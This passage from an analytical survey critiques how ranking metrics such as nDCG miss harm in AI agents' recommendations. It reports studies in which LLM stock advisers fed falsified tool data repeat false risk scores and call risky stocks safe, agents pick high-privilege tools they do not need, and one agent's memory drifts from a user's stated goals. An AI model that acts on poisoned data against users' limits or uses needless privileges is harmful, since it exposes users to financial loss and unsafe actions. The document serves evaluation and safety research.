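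| Evaluator can set the weight of credibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The filtering utility fails most of these tests, because it ignores both order and credibility.

For harmful items, the fourth requirement is probably the most important, since a falsehood does more damage when it directly answers the question. Clarke and colleagues met it in 2022 by treating very useful but incorrect pages as the worst. In 2021, the harmful levels had depended only on the source's credibility. Under NWCS, relevance makes up for falsehood, so with equal weights a page with a relevance of 4 and a credibility of 1 counts as much as one with a relevance of 2 and a credibility of 3.

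The fifth requirement is a practical problem for compatibility. A topic with no harmful pages has no harmful list to compare with, so the track had to drop three topics in 2021 and eight in 2022. As for the last requirement, compatibility produces two scores, and readers must decide how to weigh them.

Although NLRE nominally meets all eight requirements, it can give the same score to lists that clearly differ. Suppose a search finds two pages, a highly relevant one that is false and a less relevant one that is true. Whichever comes first, the list contains one error of one rank, so with equal weights both orders score 0.75. NLRE also meets the fourth requirement only loosely, because it increases the penalty for a credibility error when the same two items are also in the wrong order by relevance, which isn't the same as when they are highly relevant.

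Lioma and colleagues tested their measures on ten queries that were likely to return dubious pages, such as "Princess Diana alive" and "Vaccines bad for children". Ten assessors entered the queries into Google and graded the top five results. The average nDCG was 0.93, but the credibility of the results, measured with the F-1 score, was only 0.48. The sample is small and not representative, so these figures don't describe search in general.

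The eight requirements lack a rule that a list with no credible pages must get a low score, and an evaluator worried about harm would want to add one. For example, one set of results for "Brexit illuminati" had a credibility score of zero but an NWCS of 0.985, because NWCS compares a list only with other orders of the same five pages, and these were already in nearly the best order. With equal weights, CAM would give the same results 0.44, and WHAM would give them 0, since a harmonic mean is zero when either part is zero.

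## Do ordinary ranking metrics notice when an agent's advice becomes unsafe?

An agent's nDCG can stay almost the same while its advice becomes much less suitable for the person receiving it. In *AgentDrift*, published in March 2026, Wu and colleagues showed this by replaying the same conversations about stocks with correct and with falsified data, using seven language models. A later version, *Sell Me This Stock*, adds an eighth model and several attempted defenses, and finds the same pattern.

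### One conversation, two sets of data

The conversations come from CONV-FINRE and cover ten users, with 23 turns each. At every turn, the agent recommends a few of the ten stocks. Wu and colleagues ran each conversation twice with each model, once in a clean session, where the tools return correct data, and once in a falsified session, where they misrepresent how risky the stocks are. This gives 230 pairs of turns per model. The user's messages are identical in both sessions, but the agent keeps a separate memory for each.

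To judge suitability, the researchers gave each stock a fixed risk score from 1 (Procter & Gamble, Verizon) to 5 (Tesla). Each user's limit depends on the risk tolerance they stated in the opening interview: 2 for low, 3 for moderate and 5 for high. Five of the ten users have a low tolerance and five a moderate one. The violation rate is the share of turns in which at least one recommended stock exceeds the user's limit. The researchers always calculate it from the correct risk scores, regardless of which data the agent saw.

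A turn with one unsuitable stock counts the same as a turn with four. Other studies count differently, so their rates aren't comparable with these. *SafeCRS* (2026) counts recommended items, for instance, and *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) counts executed actions.

To measure whether quality survived the falsification, Wu and colleagues use a preservation ratio:

$$\text{preservation ratio} = \frac{1}{|T^+|}\sum_{t \in T^+}\frac{\text{nDCG of turn } t\text{, falsified}}{\text{nDCG of turn } t\text{, clean}}$$

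Here $T^+$ is the set of turns whose clean score is above zero, and $|T^+|$ is the number of such turns. Turns with a clean score of zero are excluded because their ratio would require dividing by zero. A ratio near 1 is supposed to mean that the lists are as good as before.

### nDCG hardly moves

| Model | nDCG, clean | nDCG, falsified | Preservation ratio | Violation rate, falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
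| Qwen3-32B | 0.692 | 0.700 | 1.115 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 | 0.632 | 1.029 | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.651 | 0.707 | 1.249 | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 1.046 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.723 | 1.000 | 93% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.988 | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 1.095 | 90% |

The preservation ratios were between 0.99 and 1.25, but violation rates rose from 46–78% of turns in clean sessions to 65–93% in falsified ones. Gemma's nDCG went up, so an evaluator who looked only at nDCG would conclude that the false data had improved its advice. When Wu and colleagues varied how strongly they falsified the data for Claude, nDCG stayed between 0.72 and 0.77 with no trend, and the violation rate ranged from 81% to 96%.

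nDCG wasn't completely insensitive. Claude's score fell for eight of the ten users, and the average fall of 0.02 was statistically significant (p = 0.02, before correcting for the number of tests). But few developers would worry about a fall of that size, and they could detect it only by comparing matched clean and falsified sessions. A company whose data feed has gone wrong has no clean copy of the same conversation.

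Some of the change in the recommended lists is random, because several of the models give different answers when run twice on the same data. Wu and colleagues scored the difference between two sets of lists in order and content, with 0 meaning identical. For Claude, lists from clean and falsified data differed by 0.384, while lists from two clean runs differed by 0.174. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 0.402 and 0.230. Chance could therefore account for much of the change, but not all of it.

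The study calls the overall pattern "evaluation blindness". Its formal test requires a preservation ratio within 0.05 of 1 and a violation rate above 50% in the falsified session. Three of the seven models fail this test because their ratios are too high. More seriously, an agent can pass it without any falsification. Comparing Claude's clean session with itself would give a ratio of exactly 1 and a violation rate of 78%. The increase in violations is therefore better evidence than the formal test.

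### Why the grades miss the risk

According to Wu and colleagues, the relevance grades are the same for every user. Amazon (risk score 4) and Verizon (risk score 1) have similar grades, so replacing Verizon with Amazon barely changes the nDCG of a cautious user's list, even though it makes the list unsuitable. Riskier stocks in this dataset tended to have somewhat better grades, which may be why Gemma's score rose. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) notes a similar problem in tool retrieval, where nDCG doesn't distinguish low-risk tools from high-risk ones.

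An obvious remedy is to grade the stocks separately for each user, but that may not be enough. Wang and colleagues, who built the dataset, already do this in their own utility ranking:

$$\text{utility} = \text{return} - \lambda \times \text{variance} - \gamma \times \text{drawdown}$$

All three quantities cover the previous seven days, and drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. The weights λ and γ describe how much a user dislikes swings and losses. Wang and colleagues infer them from the user's choices, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the grades are the same for everyone. Under such a formula, a high enough return makes up for any amount of risk, whereas a user's risk limit of 2 rules out a stock with a risk score of 5 whatever its return.

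Wu and colleagues tested a personalized nDCG whose grades combine the utility and safety rankings, with weights that depend on the user's risk tolerance. Its preservation ratios were still between 0.96 and 1.24. So even with safety included in the grades, the metric largely failed to detect the change when a stock's utility could offset its risk.

nDCG may also have had little room to fall. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, where models rank all ten stocks, a random order scores 0.73 and the models score between 0.92 and 0.97. Their formula standardizes return, variance and drawdown, so the utilities average zero across the ten stocks, and a random order should score about zero. A figure of 0.73 implies that they added something to the utilities before scoring. Adding the same amount to every grade moves all scores closer to 1 and makes bad lists harder to tell from good ones. The short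 lists in the replayed conversations need their own random comparison, since a preservation ratio near 1 means little if random picks would score almost as well.

To check whether the link between risk and grades explained the result, Wu and colleagues reassigned the risk scores so that the riskiest stocks had the lowest grades. Falsified data should then have lowered nDCG, but Claude's preservation ratio fell only to 0.954. They conclude that the pattern doesn't depend on the original link. But the test is weaker than it seems, because there was much less added harm for nDCG to reflect: the violation rate rose by only 3 percentage points, from 89% to 92%, compared with 14 points in the main experiment.

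### Safety-penalized nDCG with two items

Safety-penalized nDCG, or sNDCG, is meant to expose the harm by withholding credit from unsafe items:

$$\text{sNDCG} = \frac{\sum_{r} g_{\text{safe}}(r)/\log_2(r+1)}{\sum_{r} g^*_{\text{safe}}(r)/\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here $g_{\text{safe}}(r)$ is the grade of the item at position $r$, or zero if its risk score exceeds the user's limit. The ideal list in the denominator contains only safe items. Replacing nDCG with sNDCG lowers the preservation ratios to between 0.51 and 0.74, so sNDCG detects a change that nDCG does not.

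An example with two stocks shows how it behaves. Suppose the unsafe stock has a grade of 3 and the safe one has a grade of 2. Each list in the table is scored over its own length, so a list of one stock is scored with nDCG@1 and sNDCG@1.

| List | nDCG | sNDCG | Counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, safe | 1.00 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Safe, unsafe | 0.91 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Safe only | 0.67 | 1.00 | No |
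| Unsafe only | 1.00 | 0.00 | Yes |

Putting the unsafe stock first lowers sNDCG to 0.63, and recommending only the unsafe stock lowers it to zero. But a list with the safe stock first and the unsafe one second gets a perfect score, the same as a list that leaves the unsafe stock out. An unsafe item gets no credit and no penalty, so it lowers the score only if it takes a position that a safe item could have filled.

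This can easily happen in the study's setting. A user with a low risk tolerance has only four suitable stocks: Procter & Gamble, Verizon, Linde and ExxonMobil. An agent that lists these four in the best order and then adds Tesla gets an sNDCG of 1.00, even though Tesla is three points above the user's limit. Giving Tesla a negative grade would lower the score but would require a different denominator.

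The middle two rows also contradict the paper's statement that sNDCG can never exceed nDCG. A list with only the safe stock scores 2/3, or 0.67, on nDCG@1, because the best available grade is 3. On sNDCG@1 it scores 2/2, or 1.00, because the ideal list no longer contains the unsafe stock. Removing unsafe items can lower the denominator by more than the numerator.

The mistake doesn't affect the reported averages, since every model's mean sNDCG is below its mean nDCG. It matters to anyone who uses the gap between the two scores to measure how much unsafe recommendations lower an agent's score, because that gap can be negative for an agent that recommends only safe stocks.

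sNDCG also ignores how far an item exceeds the limit. For a user whose limit is 2, a stock with a score of 3 and one with a score of 5 both earn zero. Wu and colleagues cover this with a separate severity measure, which takes the riskiest stock in each list, subtracts the user's limit, and averages the excess over all turns. Between the clean and falsified sessions, it rose by 0.13 to 0.48 points, depending on the model.

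Even without falsified data, a developer choosing a model for this job could reach a different decision using sNDCG instead of nDCG. Claude has the highest nDCG in the clean sessions, but its sNDCG of 0.467 is lower than those of Mistral Large 3 (0.508) and Ministral 3 14B (0.505).

### How the preservation ratio misleads

The preservation ratio leaves out every turn with a clean score of zero. On those turns, the falsified score can only stay the same or improve, so the ratio discards possible gains and keeps the losses. Three turns show the effect:

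| Turn | Clean score | Falsified score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Left out |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The mean score hasn't changed, but the preservation ratio suggests that half the quality has gone.

Something similar probably happened with Qwen2.5-7B. Its mean sNDCG fell only from 0.278 to 0.272, yet its preservation ratio is 0.712. It recommended an average of only 1.4 stocks per turn in the clean sessions. If the only stock in a list is unsuitable, sNDCG is zero, so many of its clean turns may have dropped out.

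Dividing the mean falsified score by the mean clean score avoids the problem, because it uses every turn:

| Model | sNDCG, clean | sNDCG, falsified | Falsified mean / clean mean | Preservation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.384 | 0.305 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.383 | 0.218 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
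| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.467 | 0.290 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.505 | 0.298 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

By this calculation, sNDCG fell by 21% to 43% for six of the models and by only 2% for Qwen2.5-7B. This supports the main finding for most of the models, but not the paper's claim of a 26–49% drop across all seven.

A different bias can push the ratio up, because doubling a low score adds more to the average ratio than halving a high score takes away. If two turns score 0.4 and 0.8 with clean data, and 0.8 and 0.4 with falsified data, the mean score stays at 0.6, but the ratios are 2.0 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Gemma's preservation ratio on ordinary nDCG is also 1.25, although its mean nDCG rose by only 9%.

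It is safer to average the difference between the falsified and clean scores. In the three-turn example, the differences are −0.25, −0.25 and 0.50, which average zero. An evaluator who wants losses to count more than gains can use URisk with the clean session as the baseline. At α = 1, URisk gives −0.17 for these turns, and the extra weight on losses is explicit rather than a side effect of dropped turns.

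### The small stock list and the high clean violation rate

The agents broke users' limits on 46–78% of turns even with correct data, and falsifying the data made this worse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the high baseline and attribute it to the short list of stocks, to a rule that counts a turn as a violation if even one stock is unsuitable, and to users whose choices were riskier than their stated tolerance. They argue that the falsified data still had a real effect.

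How much does the small stock list matter? With four suitable stocks out of ten for a cautious user and six for a moderate one, we can calculate how often an agent would break the limit by picking at random:

| Stocks recommended | Low tolerance | Moderate tolerance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| 3 | 97% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 93% | 96% |

With falsified data, Claude recommended 3.4 stocks per turn and broke the limit on 93% of turns. Mistral Large 3 recommended 3.1 and broke it on 90%, and Qwen2.5-7B recommended 1.5 and broke it on 65%. These rates are all close to what random picks from this list of stocks would produce, so even the 93% rate means roughly that the advice was no more suitable than chance.

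List length is also a simpler possible explanation for the differences between models, because the models with higher violation rates tended to recommend more stocks. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models have higher violation rates because they follow their tool data more faithfully, though they caution that the models also differ in size and training. It would be fairer to compare violation rates per recommended stock. Length doesn't explain the increase within each model, because the lists were about as long in both sessions.

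The best evidence that the falsification did damage comes from the first turn, when the user has only asked for recommendations that fit their profile. Claude kept within the limit for nine of the ten users when the data was correct, but broke it for all ten when the data was falsified, and the average risk score of its recommendations rose by 1.7 points. The violation rate with correct data is 10% on this turn, not 78%, so the small stock list didn't prevent Claude from giving suitable advice.

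Later turns are harder to interpret because the replayed messages contain the users' own choices. On turn 12, for example, a user with a low stated risk tolerance says they have decided to buy Tesla after feeling more aggressive. Claude includes Tesla in its clean list, and the metric counts a violation. People could disagree about whether this is bad advice or respect for an informed decision, but it isn't the same failure as recommending a risky stock because the data listed it as safe.

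To allow for such users, Wu and colleagues also computed violation rates with a limit inferred from each person's first five choices. This lowers the rates in the falsified sessions to between 34% and 65%. Three of the ten users have a limit of 5 on this measure, which no stock can exceed, so the highest possible rate is 70%. Claude's 65% therefore means it broke the limit on about 93% of turns for the other seven users. Wu and colleagues state that the falsification caused a larger increase on this measure than on the original one. That would be a good answer to the objection, but readers can't check the size of the increase because the table cited for the clean rates lists only rates from the falsified sessions.

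The other reply is a small retail pilot with 20 products, five invented users and 15 turns per user. Claude's preservation ratio was 0.967, but it broke the limit on every turn with falsified data. The researchers describe the pilot as a rough check, not as evidence that the finding extends to other fields. The falsified data were price tiers, so the violations were closer to exceeding a budget than to causing harm. The pilot suggests that nDCG can miss a broken constraint in retail, but it adds little evidence about safety.

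Ten users is also a small sample for estimating the size of the effect. The statistical tests correctly treat each user as one observation, since the turns of a conversation aren't independent. The falsified data clearly affected the recommendations, which changed for every user with every model, but the exact violation rates may not hold for other investors or a larger market.

### Can the agent catch the problem itself?

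The agents mostly trusted their data. When they cited a risk score that had been changed, they repeated the false value 80% of the time. Claude noticed something wrong on about five of its 230 turns but recommended the stocks anyway. It also described risky stocks as safe or stable on 69% of the turns that Wu and colleagues examined for such language, compared with 14% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers point out that developers ask these agents to trust their data, because an agent that relies on its tools is less likely to make up facts.

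Inspecting the agent's memory would have missed much of the problem. In an experiment with Claude, Wu and colleagues falsified the tool data but reset the memory to its clean state before every turn. The agent broke the limit on 95% of turns, about as often as in the full experiment. When they gave it correct tool data but the memory from the falsified session, the rate was 83%, close to the clean rate of 78%.

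Still, an agent's memory can go wrong after a good start. With one cautious user, GPT-5.2 recommended three suitable stocks on the first turn despite the false data, so a test of that turn alone would have passed it. By turn 10, its memory listed a high risk tolerance, and it had replaced the user's goal of steady income with growth and wealth accumulation.

Wu and colleagues also examined Gemma's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break it into more interpretable features. Deliberately misleading risk scores produced a different pattern of activity from randomly shuffled ones. The activity therefore contained some trace of the manipulation, but this didn't make the model's recommendations safer.

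*Sell Me This Stock* reports several attempts to use such signals. Directly changing the model's internal activity recovered less than 6% of the lost safety. Asking the agent to check its own answer failed because it checked against the same false data. A comparison with what the model already knew about the stocks was a much better alarm, flagging 99–100% of falsified turns on one frontier model. But the recommendations were no more suitable overall, so an evaluator who counted only alarms would have overestimated the protection.

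The same dependence on data limits sNDCG. The metric exposed the problem in these experiments because the evaluators knew the correct risk scores. If a company calculated sNDCG from the falsified feed, it would give full credit to unsuitable stocks that the feed listed as safe. *Sell Me This Stock* therefore recommends checking suitability against a data source that the agent can't influence.

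## How is risk measured when an agent ranks tools or personal recommendations?

An agent with access to thousands of tools can't read every description before each step, so a retriever, a search engine for tools, picks a few for it. The ranked list determines what the agent can do next. A bad result can do more harm here than in web search, where an irrelevant page mostly wastes the reader's time, because a listed tool can delete files or move money if the agent calls it. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, published in August 2026, therefore measures the risk in the list before any tool runs.

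### Risky tools in the top five

The study covers 6,108 tools from two public collections, UltraTool and Seal-Tools, which also supply test queries and the correct tools for each. Every tool gets one of five risk levels:

| Level | What the tool can do | UltraTool | Seal-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read data that isn't sensitive | 47.1% | 68.9% |
| 2 | Make small reversible changes, or use personal data that isn't sensitive | 39.3% | 29.4% |
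| 3 | Use sensitive data, or make lasting changes | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | Do something irreversible, or change security or system settings | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| 5 | Cause large-scale harm, a break-in or a severe loss of privacy | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The main safety measure, RVR@5, is the share of the top five places that hold a tool at level 3 or above. A stricter measure, SRR@5, counts only levels 4 and 5. If a list contains one tool at level 3, one at level 4 and three at level 1, its RVR@5 is 0.40 and its SRR@5 is 0.20.

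To rank tools, the researchers train two small neural networks. One estimates how relevant a tool is to the query, and the other estimates the tool's risk from its description. The ranking score is

$$s(q,t) = f_{\text{rel}}(q,t) - \lambda\, f_{\text{risk}}(t)$$

where $q$ is the query, $t$ is the tool and λ sets the weight of risk. Both estimates lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks which files in a folder are old. A deletion tool has a relevance of 0.80 and a risk of 0.75, while a listing tool has a relevance of 0.75 and no risk. At λ = 0 the deletion tool comes first. At λ = 0.1, the study's main setting, it scores 0.725 and drops below the listing tool. The penalty can't exceed 0.1 at this setting, so a dangerous tool that leads by more than that on relevance keeps its place.

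The strictest version adds a rule filter that allows at most one tool at level 3 or above in the top five. It also limits tools with broad permissions and removes near-duplicates. The table gives the results on UltraTool's 1,000 test queries, and each row adds one component to the row above.

| Version | nDCG@5 | sNDCG@5 | RVR@5 | SRR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing retriever | 0.429 | 0.426 | 17.6% | 7.8% |
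| Trained for relevance | 0.558 | 0.548 | 18.8% | 9.7% |
| Risk penalty | 0.551 | 0.552 | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Scores shared among related tools | 0.562 | 0.565 | 14.5% | 6.2% |
| Rule filter | 0.522 | 0.535 | 7.3% | 1.9% |

Training for relevance alone raised nDCG by 30% and also raised the share of risky places from 17.6% to 18.8%. The researchers explain that a model that matches tools to queries more closely can also rank dangerous tools higher when they fit the query. But the increase in risk may be noise, because RVR@5 for the version in the fourth row had a standard deviation of 0.028 over three training runs, more than twice the size of the increase. The safer conclusion is that a large gain in relevance did not reduce risk.

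Safety-penalized nDCG (sNDCG) would not have revealed the problem. The existing retriever's sNDCG was 0.426, against an ordinary nDCG of 0.429, although tools at level 4 or 5 filled 7.8% of the places. Relevance training then raised sNDCG almost as much as nDCG. As with the stock lists, a dangerous tool hardly affects sNDCG if it is also irrelevant.

The rule filter's RVR@5 is low partly because the filter uses the same risk labels that RVR@5 counts. It allows at most one risky tool in the top five, so RVR@5 cannot exceed 20% for any query. Adding the filter to the existing retriever, without any training, lowers RVR@5 to 6.6%. To judge whether this makes an agent safer and still useful, we need to know which risky tools the filter removed.

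### Needless and needed risk

A user who asks an agent to delete a file needs a deletion tool, so a list that lowers risk by leaving it out isn't an improvement. The study therefore adds two measures. Safe-RVR@5 is the share of top-five places filled by risky tools on queries that don't need them, meaning those whose correct tools are all at level 1 or 2. NeedRisk-Hit@5 is the share of queries needing a tool at level 3 or above that have at least one such needed tool in the top five.

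| Version | Risky places on low-risk queries | Needed risky tool found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for relevance | 2.6% | 66% |
| Risk penalty | 1.5% | 51% |
| Scores shared among related tools | 1.5% | 49% |
| Rule filter | 1.0% | 40% |

Counts are easier to compare here because the two columns have different denominators. The published figures imply that roughly 360 of the 1,000 queries need a risky tool. On the other 640, the full set of controls removed about 50 needless risky tools from about 3,200 places. But it also left about 95 more of the 360 queries with none of the risky tools they needed. Seal-Tools shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale, with needless risky places falling from 0.9% to 0.3% and the hit rate from 73% to 55%.

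Even these two measures miss most of what the controls did. On queries that need a risky tool, the relevance-trained version filled 47% of the places with risky tools, an average of more than two in each list of five. Some were needed and others presumably weren't, but neither measure counts the unneeded ones. By the same rough calculation, over 90% of the reduction in risky places came from these queries. NeedRisk-Hit@5 also gives full credit for one needed risky tool even when the task requires several. In one example, submitting an investment, the filtered list kept only one of the four correct tools.

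An evaluator can measure unnecessary risk by comparing each choice with the least powerful option that would do the job. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills, which are written instructions that tell an agent how to carry out a kind of task and which tools to use. For each of 600 queries, the benchmark specifies the least privileged skill that is sufficient, then labels the agent's choice as exact, over-privileged, under-privileged or no action. Only over-privileged choices and no action count as failures. GPT-5.5 failed on 51.2% of queries, and Claude Opus 4.7, the best of ten models, failed on 35.5%. Opus 4.7 made an exact choice on 54.8%, so on the remaining 10% or so it chose a skill with too little privilege.

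*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use high-privilege tools when they don't need to. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. The benchmark counts a violation if the agent calls a high-privilege tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones. Violation rates ranged from 2.6% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.2 had 53 violations: 5 on its first call, 13 after trying one ordinary tool and 35 after trying two. Measuring risk only on the initial list of tools would miss this, because the agent's behavior changes after a call fails. The benchmark can't show whether an agent uses a high-privilege tool when the task requires one.

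A lower violation rate on this test doesn't always mean safer behavior. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added each tool's privilege level to its description and reran the scenarios on eight models. DeepSeek-v3.2's violation rate fell from 18.6% to 5.7%, but the share of scenarios in which it used a high-privilege tool at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. It more often tried all three ordinary tools before using a high-privilege one. The benchmark doesn't count this as a violation, although a second attempt at an ordinary tool would have worked. The model was also less likely to give up without calling any tool. Llama-3.1-8B's violation rate fell from 12.9% to 3.9%, but its task completion rate also fell, from 82% to 45%, often because it called tools that didn't exist.

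For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues also report safe completion, the share of scenarios that an agent finishes without using any high-privilege tool. Showing the privilege levels raised safe completion only from 3.9% to 5.7% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and lowered it from 69% to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B. The metric gives no credit to an agent that stops and reports the errors to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did that, and its safe completion was 12% when it was not shown the privilege levels.

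### How reliable are the risk labels?

All of these measures depend on somebody's judgment of what is risky. For *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, three language models labeled each tool from its name and description. The researchers took the median when the labels differed by one level and decided the label themselves when they differed by more. On UltraTool, all three models agreed on only 46% of the tools.

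A human auditor who hadn't seen the labels then rated 150 randomly chosen tools. The auditor matched 60% of the labels exactly and came within one level on 77%. The weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.36. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The two percentages are less impressive than they sound because most tools are harmless. About 62% of all tools are level 1, so an auditor who marked every tool as level 1 would have done slightly better on exact matches. An auditor who marked every tool as level 2 would have been within one level on 98% of them.

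The disagreements also directly affect the safety measures. The auditor differed from the released labels by two or more levels on 34 tools, mainly by giving higher levels to tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data. Two levels above any released label is at least level 3, so the auditor would count most of these tools as risky. The released labels would put only about nine tools in a random sample of 150 at level 3 or above. RVR@5 could be much higher for every version under the auditor's standard, and the ranking of versions might change. The auditor could also be wrong, but a difference of a few points in RVR@5 means little while the labels are this uncertain.

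*SkillSelect-Serve* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends sets of skills under a firm limit on total risk, and reports that its method cut risk exposure by 53%. The risk labels came from an inexpensive language model and were within one level of a stronger reference 95.8% of the time. This agreement also needs caution, because the scale has only four levels and just 1.7% of the skills are high-risk.

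People seem to agree more when the questions are concrete. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labeled 120 tools by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the effects reach beyond the user's own environment. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88 to 0.89. Parkinson and colleagues asked an independent rater whether each of 150 tools could read, write or administer. The rater agreed with their labels on 82%, a kappa of 0.70. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the rater chose "administer" where the label, drafted by a language model, was "write", so here too the human was more cautious.

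These studies used different tools and raters, so the comparison is rough. Still, an evaluator could reasonably label what each tool does and then convert those labels into a risk level using a published rule. Readers who disagreed with the rule could change it without labeling the tools again.

The risk estimate $f_{\text{risk}}(t)$ doesn't depend on the query, so a tool gets the same estimate whether it would delete a temporary file or a customer database. The researchers say that changing this would require labels for pairs of queries and tools rather than for whole tools.

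### When safety depends on the user

As with stocks, labeling the item alone isn't enough when recommending something to a person. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of financial and health advice on a seven-point scale. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 5 when the model knew nothing about the user and about 3 when it saw the user's profile. The researchers didn't check the model's ratings against human ones, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

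*SafeCRS*, from March 2026, builds the user into the measure. Its data come from Reddit conversations in which people ask for movies or games. For each movie conversation, the researchers choose one of 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore, and add a sentence in which the user mentions it. They then calculate a movie's risk for that user from IMDb's parental guide, which rates five kinds of content from 0 (none) to 3 (severe):

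$$\text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{3\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the severity of one kind of content and $w_i$ is its weight for the user's sensitivity. For an aversion to gore, the weights are 1 for violence, 0.3 for frightening scenes and 0 for everything else. A movie rated moderate (2) for both has a risk of 2.6 / 3.9, or 0.67, just above the limit of 0.66. If its frightening scenes were only mild, its risk would be 0.59 and it would pass. A matching warning on DoesTheDogDie, a site where viewers report upsetting content, raises the risk to 1 regardless of the ratings. Sensitivity to animal deaths has no weights, so only these warnings count.

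Two measures summarize the violations in a list, and lower is better for both:

$$\text{SVR@}K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \qquad\qquad \text{S-DCG@}K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{v_k}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the item in place $k$ reaches the user's limit, and 0 otherwise. The safety violation ratio, SVR, is the share of places with an unsuitable item. S-DCG gives more weight to violations near the top, where users are more likely to act on them. If the first and fourth movies in a list of five are unsuitable, SVR@5 is 2/5, or 0.40, and S-DCG@5 is 1 + 0.43, or 1.43. Moving the two movies to the last two places leaves SVR@5 at 0.40 but lowers S-DCG@5 to 0.82. The maximum S-DCG rises with the length of the list, from 2.95 for five unsuitable movies to 4.54 for ten, so its values for lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

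### Did training make the recommendations safer?

The researchers trained four small open models in two stages. They first trained the models on examples that named the unsuitable titles and left them out of the recommendations. They then rewarded the models for relevant titles and for returning exactly ten items, and penalized them for unsuitable titles, with larger penalties for those near the top of the list. The table gives some of the results for movies. Recall@10 is the share of correct titles that appear in the top ten.

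| Model | SVR@5 | S-DCG@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without this training | 35.1% | 1.03 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 21.8% | 0.67 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 1.2% | 0.039 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, before | 5.6% | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.092 |

The trained Llama model produced 96.5% fewer violations than GPT-5.2, which is the paper's headline figure, but its recall was 19% lower. Training cut the Llama model's violations by 94% and raised its recall by almost two thirds. Because the training also taught the model to recommend better in general, the rise in recall could hide a loss from the safety training. Measuring any such loss would require a version trained only for relevance, which the study doesn't include.

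The answers counted as correct are also imperfect. The researchers had filtered them for safety, but human annotators checked 50 test cases and found that the remaining answers respected the user's limit in only 74%. A model can therefore lose recall by leaving out an unsuitable title.

Some of the reported safety scores can't be right. The trained Qwen2.5-0.5B has an unrounded SVR@5 of 0.0011, which means an average of 0.0055 unsuitable movies per list of five. Each unsuitable movie adds at most 1 to S-DCG, so S-DCG@5 can't exceed 0.0055, yet the paper reports 0.32. The trained Qwen3-8B's scores conflict in the same way, but Llama-3.1-8B's are compatible.

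*SafeCRS* is also inconsistent about missing data. It states that it treats a movie as unsafe if its content ratings are missing or incomplete, so that a model can't avoid penalties by recommending obscure titles. For the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, 8.3% of the top ten recommendations fell into this group, but the reported SVR@10 is only 0.06%, so the violation ratio evidently doesn't count them. Human raters who checked recommendations from two of the trained models found violations in about 0.4% of them, which suggests that the true rate is low, though several times higher than the 0.06% reported for this model.

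The game results are much less favorable. Violations in the top five fell from 4.7% to 1.9% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose for the other three models, including from 1.9% to 7.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B had recommended almost no correct games, and the researchers warn that a model can appear safe because few of its recommendations are in the catalog. Reporting violations as a share of the recommendations that have ratings would make the comparison fairer.

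The risk formula for games is also too lenient. A game with content the user asked to avoid gets a risk of 0.6 if it is rated Teen, 0.8 if Mature and 1.0 if Adults Only. Because the limit is 0.66, a game rated Teen can never count as a violation.

Finally, the averages barely reflect how a model handles rare sensitivities. A fear of spiders or reptiles accounts for 0.03% of the movie data and a fear of needles for 0.01%, so the 1,212 test conversations probably include no one with either fear. A model could ignore both and still have a violation ratio near zero.

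## Which search metrics carry over to agents?

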